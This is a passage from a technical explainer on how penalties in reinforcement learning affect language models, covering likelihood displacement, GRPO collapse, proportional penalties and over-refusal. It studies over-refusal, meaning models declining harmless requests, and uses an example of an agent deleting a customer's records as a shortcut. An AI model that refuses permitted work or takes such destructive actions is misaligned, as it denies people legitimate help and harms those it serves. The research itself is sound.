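A more direct approach is to find the step where an attempt went wrong and penalise that step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can find it. People marked the first mistake in long agent runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific analysis. They judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible decision that turned out badly did not count as a mistake.

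The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. Scout, a much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the human labels, did better than all six. They used it to choose among an agent's finished attempts, which raised success on one set of computer tasks from 82% to 90%. They did not use it to assign penalties in training.

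Suppose a locator correctly identifies the mistaken step in 30% of 30-step attempts, and the step it picks receives the whole penalty. The real mistake then receives 30% of the blame on average, compared with about 3% if all steps share it equally. This is a large improvement, and if the wrong picks are random, training will average them out. The risk is that the locator repeatedly picks the same sound behaviour, which then receives the full penalty each time instead of a thirtieth.

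Rahman and colleagues' data suggest that such misses are likely. Invalid actions were the most common errors in their runs, but most resulted from an earlier mistake in reasoning or planning, and a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. A locator that favours visible errors would therefore repeatedly penalise the consequences of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. Penalising every first mistake also has a drawback. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained one, and heavily penalising mistakes they can recover from could make them unwilling to try anything they might have to undo.

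## Limiting the damage a negative update does to other answers

Even when the verifier is right and the correct step is penalised, the update also changes the probability of answers that were not penalised. A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, whether or not they are good. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every answer, so making a bad answer less likely can make a good one less likely too.

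### Where the lost probability goes

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model chooses each answer as a whole, and that its three possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Penalising answer k with an advantage of −1 lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − p_k, where p_k is its probability, and raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's own probability. Penalising the third answer therefore changes the three logits in proportion to +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The logit of the most likely alternative rises most, whether that answer is right or wrong.

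Raising an answer's logit doesn't always raise its probability, because the other logits change too. The table shows the probabilities after one penalty with a step size of 1.

| Answer penalised | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| First | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% |
| Second | 80.8% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Third | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |

Penalising the third answer lowers its probability by 7.4 percentage points and the second answer's by 3.7, while the first answer's rises by the total, about 11 points. If the second answer is correct, penalising a wrong answer has made the correct one less likely.

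When a small update penalises answer k, another answer becomes more likely only if its probability is above Σp² − p_k, where the sum runs over all the answers. If the third answer is penalised, that threshold is 0.46 − 0.1 = 0.36, so only the first answer becomes more likely. If the first answer is penalised, the threshold is below zero, so both of the others become more likely. Penalising a likely wrong answer therefore raises the probability of all the others, while penalising an unlikely one mostly raises the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

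### Why the push does not stop by itself

Suppose training goes on penalising the third answer.

| Penalties so far | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.0% | 0.56% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.002% |

After three penalties the third answer has almost no probability left, yet the next two penalties cut the second answer from 11.4% to 2.4%. A reward raises an answer's logit, and a penalty lowers it, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. The change from a reward therefore shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, while the change from a penalty grows towards its maximum as p approaches zero. Penalties can also keep lowering log p without limit, whereas rewards cannot raise it above 0.

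Fresh sampling is one way to limit the damage. After the first penalty, the model produces the third answer only about once in 38 attempts, so the second penalty takes longer to arrive. The average push per attempt is p(1 − p), which goes to zero as p does. This protection is absent when the wrong answers come from a fixed dataset, and weak when trainers reuse one batch of attempts for many updates.

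PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit the effect of reusing a batch. They compute the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. At the usual setting, a penalised token's gradient becomes zero once this ratio falls below 0.8. Each batch can therefore cut the token's probability by roughly a fifth, but ten such batches in a row would leave only about 11% of the original probability.

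The clip works in only one direction, so the weight on a penalty has no upper limit. If other updates have raised a penalised token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 since the model wrote it, the ratio is 5 and the penalty counts five times as much. Capping this weight has almost no downside and is worth doing when trainers take many updates from each batch. It has no effect when they take only one, because the ratio is then always 1.

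On a fixed dataset, a designer can limit negative updates in a similar way by choosing a bounded loss. Minimising the probability p of a penalised answer, instead of log p, pushes its logit down in proportion to p(1 − p). When p is 0.01, the gradient on the logit is 0.0099, compared with 0.99 for log p.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has a brake of its own. Its loss for a pair is

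$$-\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where m is the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the two answers. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−βm). At β = 0.1 this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when m reaches 20. At β = 0.002, m has to reach 1,000 before the factor falls that far, so a very low β almost removes the brake.

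DPO's loss also depends only on the gap. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 25 and the preferred answer's by 5, the gap m is 20 and the loss has improved, but the preferred answer is now less than 1% as likely as it was. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti et al., 2026) cites several studies in which preferred answers became less likely during DPO while the training objective kept improving.

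### When good and bad answers share representations

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of good answers caused by training against bad ones. The three-answer example showed a mild form of it, even though each answer had its own logit. In a network, training against a bad answer can also lower a good answer's probability through the internal state the model uses to predict each token.

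Let h be that state, a list of numbers, just before the model writes token u of a good answer, and let h′ be its state just before token v of a bad one. If training adjusts only the network's final layer, an update on v with advantage A and step size η changes the log-probability of u by about

$$\Delta \ln p(u) \approx \eta\, A\, \langle e_u - p,\; e_v - p' \rangle\, \langle h, h' \rangle$$

The angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. The vector e_u has a 1 for token u and zeros elsewhere, and p and p′ are the model's predicted probabilities at the two points. The first product compares the model's prediction errors and the second compares its internal states. A is negative for a bad answer, so the good token becomes less likely when both products have the same sign. This typically happens when two answers use the same token at similar points,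 such as when a right and a wrong attempt open with the same sensible search.

For a whole GRPO group, add up these pairs of products between one good answer and all the bad answers, and call the total B. Let C be the same total between that good answer and all the good ones, itself included. With a share q of the group right, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Token Hidden Reward*, give a theorem under which the good answer gains less probability, and may lose some, as this quantity increases:

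$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\; B \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}\; C$$

The square roots are the sizes of GRPO's penalties and rewards. A good answer is at risk when the bad answers closely resemble it and the model assigns them low probability.

Bad answers do net damage to the good answers they resemble only if the bad answers also have larger prediction errors. This is because GRPO's advantages add up to zero across a group, so a step that every attempt shares gets no net push, and a step that is more common in good attempts gets a positive one. Prediction errors depend on the model's confidence. Suppose a good and a bad answer share a token that has a single rival. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.9 in both answers, the dot product of the two prediction errors is 0.02. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.5, so the same penalty does 25 times as much damage. A model that has begun to lose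 confidence in its good steps is much easier to damage further.

### A collapse in search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, blame this negative feedback for a common failure in training models to use search engines. They used GRPO to train four versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters and with or without earlier instruction tuning. The models answered factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, with five attempts per question. The researchers based the reward on the final answer and excluded the retrieved text from the updates. All four versions collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

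The run the researchers describe in most detail had three phases. At first, the reward rose but right answers became no more likely. From about step 60 to step 120, right answers became steadily less likely, while the reward still rose and the gradients stayed stable. After step 120 their likelihood fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training broke down. The attempts did not get longer, and the share with valid searches barely changed, so neither explains the collapse.

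To isolate the effect of individual updates, the researchers took saved versions of the 3B instruction-following model from different points in training. For each of a small set of questions with both right and wrong attempts, they applied one GRPO update, measured the change in the likelihood of the right attempts, and then reset the model. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the right attempts less likely for more than half of the questions, although it was meant to make them more likely.

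Shared steps were common too. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a right attempt. Deng and colleagues did not change how these steps are blamed, which the previous section covered, but added a term to the loss that resists falls in likelihood. The term covers attempts whose advantage is zero or positive, and it applies to an action, such as one search, only if the whole action has become less likely. If an action's three tokens change in log-probability by −0.4, −0.1 and +0.3, the total is −0.2, so the term adds the two falls together and gives a penalty of 0.5λ, where λ is a weight. If the last change were +0.6 instead, the total would be positive and the penalty would be zero.

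The 3B instruction-following model collapsed around step 220 instead of step 200 with λ = 0.01, and did not collapse with λ = 0.2. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers over seven sets of questions.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| 3B instruction-following | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| 7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B instruction-following | 39.6% | 48.3% |

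The 3B base model tended to search only once. A variant that protects the final answer less, to encourage more searching, raised the model's score to 44.0%.

The GRPO figures come from the best version saved before the collapse, so part of the gain presumably comes from training for longer. The experiment shows that resisting these falls is enough to prevent the collapse. It is weaker evidence that displacement started it, since a term that holds the policy steady might help whatever the cause. Other researchers have blamed small differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. But the term adds little computation, because GRPO already computes the old and new probabilities that it compares. It is a sensible first thing to try in a search agent whose right answers are becoming less likely.

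### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues improved models by training them on penalties alone, which should have been disastrous if penalties regularly damaged good answers. Theirs is the strongest evidence that such training need not do harm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and in one version updated the model only on wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which at large k shows whether the model has kept a range of methods. The table gives percentages for MATH, a standard set of problems, and AIME 2025, a harder competition.

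| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

With a single attempt, training on wrong answers alone scored slightly below the better of PPO and GRPO, but it beat both from eight attempts up. The AIME gap at 256 attempts, 53.3% against 50.0%, is only one problem, because the competition has 30. The MATH results are more convincing, since training on right answers alone lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points while training on wrong answers alone left it unchanged. Results were similar on a second model, Qwen3-4B, where training on wrong answers alone was about level with GRPO at both 1 and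 64 attempts.

Training that only rewards right answers with +1 and training that only penalises wrong ones with −1 produce the same update when averaged over every attempt the model might make. This is because the total probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so raising the first lowers the second by the same amount. The two methods differ in practice because each update uses only a small sample of attempts.

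Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 39% of the time, and fails 1% of the time. If training only rewards correct answers, 99 attempts in 100 cause an update, and each update makes the method used more likely and the other less likely. These updates nearly cancel on average, but chance can still nearly eliminate one method. If training only penalises wrong answers, those 99 attempts leave the policy unchanged. The brake described earlier therefore protects diversity, provided the wrong answers are fresh samples from the current policy.

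Zhu and colleagues also point out that a penalty hardly changes the many ordinary words in a wrong answer that the model was nearly certain of, because it moves a token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. They contrast penalties with an entropy bonus, a common reward for spreading probability more evenly. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an entropy bonus pushes the first answer down and raises the third answer's logit most, because it favours unlikely answers regardless of their quality.

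Penalty-only training made the model worse after hundreds of steps. Keeping the right answers in training at a tenth of their usual weight avoided this problem and matched the best single-attempt score on MATH. Zhu and colleagues' evidence is also limited to Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics before any reinforcement learning.

### The same test on three base models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three base models. They trained each model on right answers only, wrong answers only, and both, for up to 300 steps.

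| Base model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess without reasoning | No steady progress, and garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

Only the first model, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, trained successfully on penalties alone, and even then its Pass@32 was only about the same as with both penalties and rewards. The garbled text is consistent with how softmax works. Repeatedly penalising likely tokens shifts their probability to other tokens the model could produce, and without rewards, training has no signal for which of those tokens to favour.

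Besides using different models, the two studies split their batches differently. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 updates, and Zhu and colleagues into four. Tang's later study therefore relied more on stale answers, where the sampling brake is weaker, which may explain some of the disagreement. Penalty-only training looks worth trying on a strong model but a poor default, and giving right answers a small weight is an easy safeguard.

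### How much weight to give penalties

Experiments in mathematics suggest that penalties should count more than rewards, which is evidence against multiplying every negative advantage by a number below 1, the simplest response to displacement. Tang and colleagues scaled either the rewards or the penalties by factors from 0.2 to 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the ratio between the two mattered, not their absolute size. The best reward-to-penalty ratio was 0.5, with penalties counting twice as much as rewards. They also tested the scheme that gives right answers a tenth of their weight, and on all three models it beat DAPO, their standard method, by about one point on average over five benchmarks.

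However, heavy penalties widened the gap between the token probabilities that the generation software and the training software compute, and such gaps can cause a collapse. Changing the ratio takes one line of code, but finding a good value takes several training runs. Cutting the penalties is worth trying when right answers are losing probability or the output is becoming garbled. Cutting them as a precaution in a healthy run would probably reduce the variety of the model's answers for no benefit.

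### Sparing the tokens that good answers need

A more selective remedy keeps the penalty on a bad answer but reduces it for tokens that good answers also depend on. GAW-PO does this for DPO. For each token in a rejected answer, it computes the gradient that would make that token more likely. It takes the dot product of that gradient with the gradient for the preferred answer in the same pair, and with the average gradient for all the preferred answers in the dataset. Let s be the larger of the two results. The token's penalty is then multiplied by

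$$w = \sigma\left(-\frac{s}{\max |s|}\right)$$

where the maximum is over the tokens of that answer. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A token whose gradient points the same way as the preferred answer's gets a low weight, an unrelated token gets 0.5, and a conflicting token gets a high one. If a rejected solution sets out a calculation correctly and then copies one number wrongly, the penalty should fall mainly on the wrong number.

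Because no weight exceeds 0.73, the method also substantially reduces the total penalty. To test whether this reduction alone explained the benefit, Dutulescu and colleagues tried random and uniform weights with the same average, and both did worse.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks. Their method averaged 41.99%, compared with 41.02% for ordinary DPO and 41.34% for the best of the other methods. Most of the gain over DPO came from a set of reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 45.5% to 49.8%, and a coding test, where it rose from 21.4% to 24.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 33.3% to 29.8%.

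GAW-PO made a much larger difference at low values of β, where DPO itself does little to limit how far the model changes. DPO did best at β = 0.02, but at 0.002 the model it trained lost almost all its ability. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, with an average of 47.8%, higher than DPO's average at any setting tried. This fits the idea that much of the damage in aggressive DPO comes from penalties on tokens that good answers need.

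Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, and each training run took about 40. A single run with the method therefore takes about two and a half times as much GPU time as DPO. Over ten runs on the same data, the method adds only 16%, because the weights can be reused. The method makes most sense for a team that will train on one dataset many times and wants to move far from the starting model. In online reinforcement learning, the answers are new at every step, so a team would have to keep recomputing the weights. Dutulescu and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

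*Token Hidden Reward* uses the prediction errors and internal states in the formula above to give each token in GRPO training a score that approximates its effect on the probability of the group's right answers. Most scores are close to zero, and training only on the few tokens with large scores worked about as well as training on all tokens. On mathematics problems, giving more weight to tokens that raise the probability of right answers, and less to tokens that lower it, improved accuracy on a single attempt. The reverse weighting improved Pass@k, because limiting the probability of right answers already found leaves more for others. Suppressing displacement therefore suits a designer who needs one reliable answer, while one who can check many attempts may want to tolerate some of it.

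### Choosing which wrong answers to penalise

The first table in this section suggests that penalising wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability could limit the damage without changing the loss. Penalising an answer with 60% probability raised the probability of both alternatives, while penalising one with 10% probability raised only that of the most likely answer. Unlikely wrong answers also produce the large prediction errors that drive displacement.

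Tang and colleagues found the same pattern among tokens. Stronger penalties on the most likely tokens in wrong answers kept the model's choices varied, while stronger penalties on the least likely tokens narrowed them. Their method, A3PO, starts by doubling the penalty on the most likely 20% of tokens in wrong answers and the reward on the least likely 20% in right ones, then returns both to normal over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base it averaged 53.2% over three mathematics tests, compared with 50.8% without the extra penalty and 48.3% without either change. A3PO's extra penalty is almost the opposite of TTPO's mask, which keeps the penalty on tokens the model gave a low probability. The mask is meant to locate the mistake and A3PO is meant to preserve variety, so a designer has to choose which problem is more urgent.

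Wrong answers sampled from the current model are usually plausible, since it rarely generates answers to which it assigns low probability. Deliberately selecting plausible wrong answers is more useful with a fixed dataset, where the rejected answers may come from another model. One extra pass through the data, which takes little compute compared with training, gives the current model's probability for each rejected answer, and a designer can then drop the least likely ones. An unlikely but dangerous answer may be worth penalising despite the side effects.

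Penalising a plausible wrong answer still does little good if the model has no good alternative. Suppose a problem has 100 equally likely answers, only one of them right. Penalising one wrong answer gives the right answer only 1/99 of the lost probability, and the other 98 wrong answers get the rest. If a problem has two equally likely answers and the wrong one is penalised, all the lost probability goes to the right one. Both penalties may do equal harm through shared representations, but the first brings far less benefit.

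Scaling down the penalty on unsolved problems, where every sampled attempt failed, can limit the damage to other answers. Ordinary GRPO doesn't need this, because a group of attempts that all fail with the same reward has no effect on its updates. It matters for methods that penalise every failure in full, such as CoRPO or training on wrong answers alone. With a factor of a quarter, eight failures on an unsolved problem carry the same total penalty as two failures elsewhere. The scaling requires no extra computation, but the model is slower to stop giving wrong answers on hard problems. It is therefore worth using when unsolved problems supply a large share of the penalties and right answers on other problems are becoming less likely.

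## Matching the penalty to the seriousness of the fault

A penalty can be out of proportion to the harm a fault does or to the penalties for other faults. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes a customer's records to avoid two late replies, the relative penalties were wrong because a late reply and a deletion each carried a penalty of 1.

### Why slight faults should cost less than grave ones

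George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) made the same point about criminal law. If a minor assault and a murder both carry the death penalty, an attacker has no further reason to stop at assault. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he faces no extra punishment for stealing 5,000. Stigler called the added discouragement against a worse offence "marginal deterrence", and it disappears when every offence carries the same punishment.

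The argument doesn't depend on human psychology, since training also favours the option with the higher reward. Suppose an agent needs disk space to finish a job. Deleting temporary files earns a task reward of 4 and is a minor fault, because it slows the next job. Deleting a customer's records is quicker and earns 5, but it is a serious fault. Stopping earns 0.

| Penalty, temporary files | Penalty, records | Net reward, temporary files | Net reward, records | Best option |
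|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Delete records |
| 10 | 10 | −6 | −5 | Stop |
| 1 | 50 | 3 | −45 | Delete temporary files |
| 5 | 250 | −1 | −245 | Stop |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 3.99 | 4.5 | Delete records |

With both penalties at 10, stopping is best, but deleting the records still scores better than deleting the temporary files. An agent that is going to commit one of these faults therefore has no reason to choose the less serious one. The last three rows all keep the penalties at a ratio of 50 to 1, but only one produces the intended behaviour. Stigler likewise warned that doubling or halving a well-designed schedule of punishments distorts it.

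The chance of detection matters too. Stigler treated the expected punishment as roughly the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a checker detects every deleted temporary file but only 2% of deleted records, a penalty of 1 for a file and a penalty of 50 for a record both average 1 per deletion, and the agent goes back to deleting records. Serious faults that are hard to detect need better checks or larger penalties.

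In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) studied how punishments should rise with harm when the authorities monitor every act at the same rate. They found that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. The result depends on the costs of enforcement, so it does not provide penalty values for a training run. But it supports leaving trivial faults unpenalised, which also preserves the gap in penalty between slight and grave faults.

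Under group normalisation, one very large penalty shrinks the differences between the other attempts' advantages. If a clean success receives +1, two slight faults −1 each and a serious fault −50, the slight faults each get an advantage of 0.55, close to the success's 0.64. If the serious fault receives −5 instead, the slight faults get 0.23 and the success gets 1.15. A designer may therefore want to cap the largest penalty, while keeping it large enough to discourage the serious fault.

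### Over-refusal as a problem of proportion

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Let h be the benefit of answering a harmless request, L the penalty for assisting harm, and q the chance that a request is harmful. If refusing earns 0, the earlier break-even formula means that refusing pays when

$$q > \frac{h}{h + L}$$

At h = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%. Refusing a request that is 98% likely to be harmless then has a higher expected reward than answering it.

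Suppose 1,000 requests mention a dangerous subject and 20 of them are harmful. The model can distinguish a group of 900 that contains 2 harmful requests from a group of 100 that contains 18. The table shows the best policy for each penalty, with h = 1.

| Penalty L | Refuse above | Requests answered | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
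| 9 | 10% | 900 | 2 | 82 |
| 99 | 1% | 900 | 2 | 82 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 980 |

If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, every request would have a 2% chance of being harmful, and at L = 99 the best policy would be to refuse all 1,000. Learning to separate the groups lets it answer 898 harmless requests at the same penalty. Over-refusal can therefore come from an excessive penalty or from failing to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and reducing the penalty addresses only the first cause.

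### Why correct labels still lead to refusals

Safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with answers. A model can learn to over-refuse even when every label is correct.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the problem to what they call refusal triggers, which are harmless cues inside harmful requests that the model learns to associate with refusal. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Training the model to refuse the request also links those harmless parts to refusal.

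To test this, they used another language model to remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details, which suggests that the model was refusing requests because they resembled the training requests.

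Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked at the updates themselves. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from different harmful requests point in similar directions and add up. On harmless look-alikes, these gradients align more closely with the gradient that would teach a refusal than with the one that would teach a helpful answer. Let m be the log-probability of refusing a look-alike minus the log-probability of helping. One update on harmful requests, with step size η, changes m by about

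$$\Delta m \approx \eta\, \langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harmful}} \rangle$$

This is the same kind of side effect as likelihood displacement. If the dot product is 0.4 and η is 0.01, 500 updates raise m by 2. If the model can only refuse or help, this raises a 5% refusal rate on a look-alike to 28%, unless other training examples counteract it.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the internal states of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were separate around layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, so the overlap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the model has information distinguishing the two kinds of request and uses it poorly when generating a reply.

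### How often current models over-refuse

Developers report that their models very rarely refuse harmless requests in the developers' own tests. In its report on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic gives the share of harmless single requests that each model refused without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds).

| Model | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm | Disordered eating |
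|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.63% | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.44% | 0.23% | 0.09% |

Opus 5 also responded safely to between 96.9% and 100% of the risky requests on these topics, so the low refusal rates don't come from answering everything. However, Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

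Public benchmarks built from prompts that tend to provoke refusals give much higher figures. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 such prompts, 5,914 of them labelled harmless. An input classifier, a separate program that screens requests before the model answers, blocked 794 prompts sent to Opus 5, including 517 labelled harmless (8.7% of all the harmless prompts). The model itself wrote another 790 refusals, some of them to harmful prompts. About half of the refusals therefore came from the classifier, and changing the model's training penalties would not have removed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 classifier blocks, and two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had none.

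*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Across 19 models in May 2026, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and colleagues measured discrimination with Youden's J, here the share of high-risk requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 90% of high-risk requests and 85% of harmless ones scores only 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 5% scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. The measure counts every refusal of a high-risk request as correct, which is debatable, since a protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

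### Grading the answer instead of the request

Safety training has traditionally taught a model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach can be brittle. OpenAI's o3 refused a request for technical details about igniting a fireworks material when the wording sounded suspicious, but gave the same details in full when the wording was neutral.

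Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply instead. One reward model gives a helpfulness score h and another a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The value of s is 1 for a reply that follows the safety policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline or minor violation. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives and explaining a refusal. The table applies the formula to illustrative scores for a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

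| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

This reward makes refusing outright a poor choice whenever a safe and useful reply exists. To isolate its effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's replies safe, against 87% for the second. They found the first model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second's in 30%. The first model's share of replies rated clearly unsafe was also a third lower.

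An automated grader also rated the unsafe replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT on a four-level scale, from negligible to high. The scale combined how bad the harm could be with how likely it was. Under the new reward, the remaining failures shifted towards the lower levels. Safety got slightly worse on openly malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably less severe.

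The formula has limits as a severity scale. Every definite violation scores 0, so the model receives no more reward for a moderate violation than for a catastrophic one. A safe but completely useless reply would also score 0. A full answer with h = 1 and a chance q of scoring 0 for safety averages 1 − q, which is higher than the general explanation's 0.6 whenever q is below 40%. A designer who wants the model to stop giving full answers once that risk reaches 1% would need to add a separate penalty for violations.

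More informative refusals can also reveal too much. Anthropic found that Opus 5 explained its refusals more fully than its predecessor, and that this sometimes gave away operational detail. For example, when it declined to help with a coordinated campaign of fake social media posts, its explanation could have helped the user anticipate how platforms detect such campaigns. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative: it keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing, and tries only to make the refusals more constructive.

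### Training on harmless look-alikes

If a model has learned to refuse harmless cues, trainers can show it those cues in requests it should answer. Xue and colleagues made 248 harmless requests by removing the harmful intent from their training data, and compared them with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. The table shows the results for the same version of Llama 3. The harmless prompts in the second column come from OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe requests that look dangerous.

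| Harmless examples in training | Refused, OR-Bench | Refused, school mathematics | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training at all | 16.8% | 0% | 84.6% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 99.9% | 95.8% | 0% |
| 248 matched examples | 59.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The small matched set did far better than the large general one, but the model still refused most of the OR-Bench prompts, and it also answered more harmful requests. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where the matched examples cut refusals on OR-Bench from 98.5% to 57.1% but raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0.3% to 9.7%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so these rates are approximate.

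Training on harmless requests that look harmful doesn't always reduce over-refusal by itself. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned older chat models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 of these look-alikes. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 26% to 66% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but fell from 62% to 58% for Gemma-7B.

The paper's method, GOAL, finds the ten directions that account for most of the gradient from harmful requests, and removes the part of each look-alike's update that lies along them. It leaves the updates on harmful requests unchanged. A further training term pushes the model's internal states for harmful requests and look-alikes apart. GOAL raised the two models' answer rates to 77% and 70%. On one set of safety tests, Llama scored 99.8% before training, 97.9% after plain fine-tuning and 98.6% with GOAL, so GOAL reduced safety only slightly.

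### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that models often decide to refuse before properly considering what a request could mean. Kim and Kumar used separate rewards, one for reasoning that explored a request's harmful readings and another for a safe final answer. On harmless requests, they rewarded helpfulness.

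Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. Training with a reward for the final answer alone gave 0.892. Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole response gave 0.910, so assigning each reward to the right part of the response accounted for about half of the gain over the final-answer reward alone.

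The combined measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared scores, which is lenient towards models that do well on one score and badly on the other. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still score 0.71. The approach also deliberately produces harmful reasoning, so it suits only systems that hide their reasoning from users.

### When the reward model's scale is wrong

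Severity can get lost before anyone sets a penalty. Trainers usually build a reward model from comparisons in which people choose the better of two replies. The standard method fits scores r so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

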